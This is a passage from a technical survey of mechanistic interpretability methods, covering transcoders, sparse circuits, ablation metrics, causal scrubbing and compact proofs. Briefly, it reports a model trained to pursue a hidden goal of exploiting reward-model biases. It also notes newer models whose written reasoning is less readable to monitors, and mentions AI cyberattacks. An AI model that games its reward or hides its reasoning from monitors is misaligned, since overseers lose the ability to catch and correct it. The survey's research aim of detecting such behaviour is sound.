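The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where 0% would be a perfect copy. The part they fail to reproduce enters the graphs as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, so paths cannot be traced back past them. One measure of how much this limits a graph is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the share was 61% with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with ordinary ones. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

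Fixing the attention patterns also hides how the model computes them. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not why the head attended to it. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in two-layer transformers, so here the newer method reveals less than the older one did.

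Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which requires further judgement.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They make clear that this figure is an impression. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

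### Training networks that are easier to read

If a trained network is hard to interpret, one alternative is to train one that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers that continue Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

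They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% on the right answer. On average, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense transformer that predicted code about equally well.

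One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, predicts whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP layer contains a neuron that is positive on either kind of mark, and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where a positive value promotes a double mark. The main components have 41 connections in all, 32 of which play no part in this task.

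Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Like the bracket-checking transformer of the previous section, it uses an average. One attention head computes roughly the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets, and a second head applies a threshold. This design should fail on some long nested lists, because they can have the same average as short flat ones. For example, two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, and so does one among 20. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists, and the full network did fail on them, as did dense transformers of similar ability. A description that predicts a new kind of error is worth much more than one that only fits known behaviour, but the researchers did not use this one to calculate how often the network would fail.

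The number of connections in a circuit can be measured, but whether a person can understand the circuit is a matter of judgement. Gao and colleagues made that judgement for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each task took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a broader check of single weights. In that study, people or programs could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in dense models, though the same weight can play different roles in different circuits.

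Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a network larger with the same number of nonzero weights makes it both more capable and more readable, but the team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To apply their method to ordinary models, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and carried the change across the bridge, the dense network became much more likely to write the other type of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon.

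### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network as it is and looks for structure in its weights instead of its activations. Gao and colleagues cite two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both write the weights as a sum of simpler pieces,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

and look for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any one input, so that removing the others barely changes the output.

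The toy models of superposition provide an example of a good way to split up weights. Their matrix W has one column for each feature. If only the third feature is active, h = Wx depends only on the third column, so the others could be set to zero without changing h. The columns are therefore the natural pieces, even though their directions overlap.

Researchers can measure how closely the pieces add up to the original weights, and how much the output changes when they remove the supposedly irrelevant ones. They still have to interpret what each piece does. In a toy model, they can check their interpretation against the known structure, which isn't possible for a language model because its structure isn't known.

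### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure tested. But the two studies compared neurons with different alternatives, so both results could hold.

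Cammarata makes the boldest claim, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Counting a neuron's jobs takes judgement. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might count two jobs, while someone who knew this history would see one job that grew. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on such choices and on how weak an activation can be and still count, and presents it as a rough indication.

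Shone and Dunlap get a low count of mixed neurons partly because they look at what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what activates it. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but both times the neuron promotes the name "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact, so a single readable neuron is still only a small part of an explanation.

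In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced some of this judgement with measurement. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many blocks and runs only a few on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. It was right 95% of the time, but the task was an easy one, telling suitable passages from random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

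These are numerical predictions, but each concerns only one neuron, and an account of a whole model has to combine very many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So larger models are relatively sparser but harder to describe in full. inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested needs 12% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a block that runs on every token.

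Perfect one-line labels for all 286,000 of those neurons would not be enough to predict the model's output. A prediction would also require knowing how strongly each neuron activates and how to combine the activations, and the obvious way to combine them is to run the model.

### Useful now or understood in full?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team proposed judging interpretability by its usefulness on concrete tasks. A strong reason to do this is that a task's result doesn't depend on how good the explanation sounds. Plausible labels can easily be wrong, as the mislabelled addition features show.

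Lindsey gives a more urgent reason in the December 2026 update on Anthropic's priorities. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need to inspect internal activity directly, and they can't wait for a complete theory. Anthropic's team also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

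Partial methods can already help with such work. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was to give higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the task itself. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues that the team tried, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

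Explaining that tiny part of the model was enough to connect the hidden goal to the behaviour. But the researchers already knew the goal when they looked for it, and they had to run the altered model to get the 12% because the graph showed only the direction of the change. In another test, the model showed another of the biases by recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, and most of the influence behind that recommendation came from paths that did not involve these features.

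*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with simpler and more specialised tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer can act on such a finding without knowing how the rest of the model works.

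Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's central argument is that future models may differ greatly from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. We can't learn this just from a method's usefulness on present tasks, because it can pass every available test for reasons that no longer hold in the next model.

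testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point about the neuron results by returning to the field's original purpose. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering would help people anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may say little about such behaviour, since it could arise on inputs quite unlike the ones the researchers used.

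The usual reply is that full understanding may be out of reach. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Even if simple descriptions exist, circuits as detailed as the ones they study would become enormous, and people would probably need AI systems to understand them. As a compromise, they suggest training a sparse counterpart of a powerful model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks, but the evidence so far consists mostly of individual parts that people can understand.

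ARC sides with the ambitious camp but criticises its choice of models to study. It thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC thinks one cause is confusion about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. Researchers can always add nodes to an attribution graph or improve its labels, and the method has no criterion for when the graph is complete. Under ARC's numerical standard, the error of the estimate shows how much of the explanation is missing.

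Whether a qualitative account is enough depends on the question. A rough graph and a well-chosen intervention may be enough to find out whether a hidden goal influences an answer. But we can't get the probability of a rare catastrophe from labels. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. It is more interested in estimating such probabilities than in understanding for its own sake, and expects even partial success to have practical uses.

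## How are explanations tested, and what do the tests leave open?

To test an explanation, researchers almost always change some of the network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the modular addition network, and Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones. The methods differ in what they replace the original activity with, and this choice can greatly change the result.

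### Removing a neuron

An ablation removes part of a network to see what depends on it. Later neurons still require an input in place of the removed part's output, so researchers usually substitute zero, the part's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on another randomly chosen input, which is called resampling.

The ten-weight network from the first section shows why the choice matters. After its second step, its neurons hold A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and it outputs "first" if A is larger. Suppose we remove B at that point and break any ties at random.

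| Replacement for B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Zero | 75% |
| B's average, 0.56 | 84.5% |
| B's value on another random input | 75% |

If B is replaced with zero, the network is still right whenever x₁ is larger. Otherwise both neurons are at zero and its accuracy falls to chance. If B is replaced with its average, the network is right whenever x₀ is larger, but wrong when x₁ is larger by less than 0.56, which happens on 15.5% of inputs. Replacing B therefore lowers accuracy by 25 or 15.5 percentage points, depending on the method.

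In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one relevant respect, such as a name, and replace some activations in the first run with the corresponding ones from the second. If the output changes to match the second input, those activations carried the information about that difference.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The most-studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". A common measure of success is the faithfulness score:

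faithfulness = 100% × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

Faithfulness is the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names when only the circuit is intact, divided by the same gap in the full model. If the full model gives the right name, "Mary", 16 and the wrong name, "John", 12, and the circuit gives them 14 and 11, the faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. A result above 100% means that the gap is larger with the circuit alone than in the full model, and a negative result means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher score.

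If a second prompt gives a gap of only 0.5 for the full model and 1 for the circuit, faithfulness on that prompt is 200%. The average of the two prompts' percentages is then 137.5%, which suggests that the circuit overshoots. But dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%, which suggests that it falls a little short.

Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps before computing a percentage and reported 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried other reasonable methods on the same circuit. Averaging the percentages instead gave a substantially higher score. So did ablating the connections between components instead of whole components, and in the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score was well over 100%. Replacing activations with resampled values tended to give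 lower scores than replacing them with averages, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination.

Scores also varied greatly from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen because the formula divides by the full model's gap, which can be close to zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports strange average scores for other circuits, one of 348% and another of 7%.

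Miller and colleagues argue that none of these methods is simply correct, because the choice of ablation is part of the question. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling preserves this information and makes the connection look unnecessary, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection look essential. Similarly, zero ablation in GPT-2 would pick out both the parts that decide that the next word should be a name and the parts that choose between "Mary" and "John". Ablation with averages over similar sentences would pick out only the parts that choose between the two names.

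A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through formal statistical tests. Three of the tests were strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
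- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two circuits that a compiler built into small transformers passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, and another passed only minimality. The other two, both from GPT-2 small, passed none of the tests. One of these was the circuit for "Mary" and "John".

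But those two circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Shi and colleagues could still remove about a fifth of the connections from the names circuit, and about half from the other, without much loss of faithfulness. So the researchers who found these circuits had located something real but included many connections it didn't need. Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than failing them, at least for equivalence and independence, because a circuit passes those two by default if there is too little data to show a difference.

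### Testing what each part computes

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests where a computation takes place, but not what each part of the circuit computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tests both.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Someone proposes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. The test of this hypothesis goes as follows:

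1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backwards from the output. For D, pick a random input for which the combined result is the same, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about whether the first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one that agrees about the second number, such as (7, 2, 5).
4. For C, pick any input at all.
5. Run the network with all these replacements in place at once, and average the loss over many repetitions.

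If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should matter. The score compares the loss after scrubbing with the original loss and with the loss after shuffling the correct answers at random:

recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. For the bracket-checking transformer, the hypothesis scored 88% when it specified how two of the three later heads get their information, 84% when it specified this only for the third head, and the 72% mentioned earlier when it specified this for all three.

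Redwood's second test examined the attention heads of a two-layer transformer that predict "Sally" after "Aunt" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. On text where this often helps, the usual account, in which the heads match only the current token, recovered 35% of the performance. Redwood then allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to use information from several additional routes, which raised the figure to 86%. The usual account describes something the heads do, but a reader could not have learned from it how much was missing.

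A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out parts of the network that work against the behaviour. Some hypotheses can't be tested at all, because the dataset contains no second input with the required property.

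Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later commented on Redwood Research's article that the method's results had led the team to abandon interpretability within months. Shlegeris thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. According to a reply in the same discussion, the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This fits the pattern so far, in which explanations of very small networks do better in the tests.

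### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers write down a candidate algorithm and decide which activations hold each of its intermediate values. They then change a value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output.

A natural candidate explanation for the ten-weight network is the algorithm "store the first number, then compare it with the second". To test it, we run the network on (0.5, 2) but replace its activations after the first step with those from a run on (3, −1). The same swap in the algorithm replaces the stored 0.5 with 3. The algorithm then compares 3 with 2 and outputs "second", the position of the smaller number. In the network, A starts the second step at 3 and B at 0. This gives A = ReLU(−3 + 2) = 0 and B =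 ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the network also outputs "second". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree, which is 100% here.

In larger networks, an intermediate value is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map to translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and translate the activations back. Most studies use linear maps, which can only pick out directions. Researchers also have to think of the right algorithm to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss the structure that is there.

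Even if an algorithm passes a test perfectly, others may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit.

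They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The team also used causal abstraction to test two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they assign different functions to the same neurons or place the same function in different parts of the network.

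XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so it is unusually easy to fit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, but larger networks had more. Going from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

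Choosing the simplest explanation would leave fewer candidates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject a circuit in favor of an entirely different one. A finer measurement can sometimes distinguish between explanations. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition can both reach perfect accuracy, but the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs only in the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell them apart.

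### When the test can fit anything

Alignment maps don't have to be linear, and some features of language models seem to have more complicated shapes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce identical activations in any layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

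The reason is roughly that a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can replace each pattern with one that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The match is then perfect because the map, rather than the network, determines the correct output.

Sutter and colleagues then found such maps in practice when they tested an algorithm for the "Mary" and "John" task on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% even for random networks, which can't do the task. For the largest model, it stayed close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With a linear map, the accuracy followed the model's own ability much more closely as it rose.

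The maps could not fit everything. A map trained on one set of names failed when tested on another. In a separate experiment on a small MLP, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. These failures suggest two safeguards, restricting the map and testing it on new kinds of input, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A good result with a linear map is only as convincing as the assumption that the network stores its features as directions.

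### Random networks as a control

Random networks are also a useful check on other methods. An explanation of a trained network should reflect something the network learned, so if a method gives equally good results on random weights, those results probably reflect something else.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the random versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A separate language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, it used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text.

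In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave a word a new random representation each time it occurred, so it was possible to fail the test. In the smallest models, trained networks scored noticeably better than random ones.

A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find easily described features for single words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained networks, but not random ones, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. So the autoencoders may well have found learned features in the trained networks, but the usual scores couldn't show this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares autoencoders with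 random baselines.

### A circuit as an estimate

Researchers often find circuits with a program that measures or approximates the effect of patching each connection, averages that effect over a set of prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest averages. A different set of prompts would give different averages and perhaps a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) therefore proposes treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and reporting how much it varies.

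They measured this variation with the bootstrap, a standard technique. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing the same prompt to appear more than once, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average overlap across three language models and three tasks was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 25 connections each would share about 18. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799.

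In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average, so averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error to about 5% of the average. But exact patching is too slow for most work, and with the usual approximation the variation was often larger than the average. The program then keeps only connections whose average effect passes a cutoff, so a small change in that average can add a connection to the circuit or remove it.

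The researcher's own settings can matter even more. For a task about choosing a later year, two versions of the search on the same model found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, but reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%. Finding one of these circuits and measuring its error rate would not have revealed that the other existed.

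Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling for calling a circuit stable. Their measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail because its peripheral connections vary, even if its core connections stay the same. The instability also doesn't prove that a network has several equally good circuits, because some of it may come from small datasets and rough approximations.

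### What a passed test supports

All of these tests run the network on a sample of inputs, so their results have the same limits as any estimate from a sample. With c = ½ in place of 1, the ten-weight network is right 89.8% of the time. If we test this version against the algorithm "remember the first number, then compare", using random pairs of inputs, the interchange-intervention accuracy is also 89.8%. The two figures match only because each swap amounts to running the network on a new random pair. In the first section, we derived the same figure from the weights using the wedge argument.

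These tests can also miss rare failures, such as the one input in 13,000 that ARC's trained two-neuron network gets wrong. Redwood Research compares its method to an argument that later evidence can overturn, rather than to a mathematical proof.

Many researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't need to be proven or unique, as long as it lets people predict and control what a network does. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view in their discussion of the XOR network, using a dispute about alignment maps as an example. Critics had shown that an intervention can work by activating normally dormant pathways, so an explanation based on it would misrepresent how the network usually works. Defenders answered that the explanation still let people predict and change the behaviour.

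This is a good answer for many purposes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for a hidden goal, the unwanted extra verse became much less common, and that result would stand even if a different set of features described the model equally well. The answer is weaker when people rely on an explanation for inputs unlike the ones they tested. Sutter and colleagues trained maps that gave almost perfect control over the models' answers for familiar names but lost that control for new names.

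## Can an explanation be turned into a proof of accuracy?

A proof of a network's accuracy can cover every possible input, while a test covers only a sample. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it would take far too long for most networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how much of this checking an explanation can replace.

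A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy and is shorter than checking every input. The first part is a mathematical argument that a certain computation on the weights never produces a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second part is running that computation on a particular network, which gives the lower bound. The number of arithmetic operations in this run measures the length of the proof.

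### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each starting from different random weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and on average the networks get 99.92% of them right.

The researchers first worked out the mechanism. The attention head favours larger numbers, and adding one to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so each number raises its own score as an answer in proportion to the attention it receives. On (50, 12, 31, 7), nearly all the attention goes to 50. On (50, 49, 49, 49), the 50 gets only about 53% and the three 49s share the rest, which makes this kind of input harder.

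To build a proof from this, they multiply the weight matrices together into five tables. The network makes its prediction at the last number in the list, and the first table shows how much attention each number gets, given that last number. The second shows how much each number adds to the score of every answer when the head copies it. The third shows how much the last number adds to the scores without passing through the head. The other two show the effects of position, which are small.

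Leave position aside for now, and consider whether the wrong answer 31 could beat 50 on the input (50, 12, 31, 7). Let e(t) be the attention to the number t before the network scales all attention to add up to 1. Let d(t) be how much more t contributes to the score of 31 than to the score of 50, including the direct contribution of the last number. With g(t) = e(t) × d(t), the right answer beats 31 exactly when

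g(50) + g(12) + g(31) + g(7) < 0

The scaling only divides this sum by a positive number, so it can't change the sign. The sum is also the average of two others:

g(50) + 2g(12) + g(7)
g(50) + 2g(31) + g(7)

These belong to the inputs (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7). If the network gets both right, both sums are negative, and so is their average. The same holds for every other wrong answer. The network must therefore also get (50, 12, 31, 7) right, and we can conclude this without running it on that input.

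So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are only 87,360 ways to choose them when the third number is smaller than the largest. For each choice, the computation uses the worst possible order to account for position. An original input counts as right only if all the simpler inputs that cover it pass.

Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It takes about 34 million operations, compared with about 140 trillion for checking every input, and gives an average bound of 95.3%. The difference in computation is much larger for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4%, while the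 estimated true accuracy is 99.5%.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The explanation allows further shortcuts. A number five below the largest gets only about 1/480 as much attention, so it hardly matters which small number it is. A shorter proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and use a worst-case bound on what the head copies from them. The proof also bounds several parts of the network separately, instead of checking every combination.

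Bounding the parts of a score separately can give a much looser bound than necessary. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g, that both depend on the same number y. At y = 1, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. At y = 2, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. The sum never falls below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, which combines f at y = 2 with g at y = 1. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of g at each y into f. The new f is then 10 in both cases, the rest of g is at least −1, and the bound is 9.

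This trick works when g depends mostly on y, and researchers need to understand the network to know where that is true. The trick doubled the average bound with almost no extra computation.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
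| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

If the explanation is right, the unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully. Without an explanation, these are the 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the shorter kind. Strategies that used more of the explanation generally gave shorter proofs and looser bounds. But within one type of proof, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. For example, some proofs treat the attention table as a single pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks whose tables were more dominated by this pattern.

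The proofs also exposed a gap in the explanation of the copying step. The researchers had no detailed account of how the weights carry it out, and they found no computationally efficient way to bound it without multiplying out its whole table. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into these networks.

### How small errors ruin a bound

The attention table is the product of several matrices, and its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Reducing each matrix to its main pattern separately and bounding what is left over saves work, but it makes the accuracy bound trivial. Although each leftover is small, Gross and colleagues knew of no structure in how the leftovers combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

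A made-up example shows how quickly worst-case bounds can grow. Suppose each neuron in a network adds up 1,024 inputs with weights of +1/32 or −1/32, and each input is off by 0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is typically off by about 0.01. In the worst case, the errors all add in the same direction and the sum is off by 1,024 × 0.01/32 = 0.32. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but a bound based on the worst case at every layer is about 328.

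Multiplying everything out would avoid the problem but give up the saving. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. In episode 40 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Gross gives the example of a network that stores many features in nearly perpendicular directions. Random directions usually overlap very little, but proving this for a particular set requires comparing every pair, or about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 directions. Gross thinks a faster proof would require either choosing the directions systematically or solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

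### Two explanations of the same network

Proofs can also help settle disagreements between explanations. The best example comes from networks that learn to combine reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five items, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network receives two reorderings and must output the combined one. A set with an operation of this kind is called a group, and addition modulo 113 gives another example.

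Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b.
2. It multiplies them.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c, and adding up the diagonal entries.

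This sum is largest when c is the combined reordering, because undoing c then puts everything back in its original place. When the matrices are rotations, the method becomes the cosine algorithm for modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in their main network's scores, and that scores rebuilt from those two alone gave a 70% lower test loss. But they didn't show how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices.

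In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found instead that most neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, the 24 reorderings that move item 5 to slot 1 form a coset.

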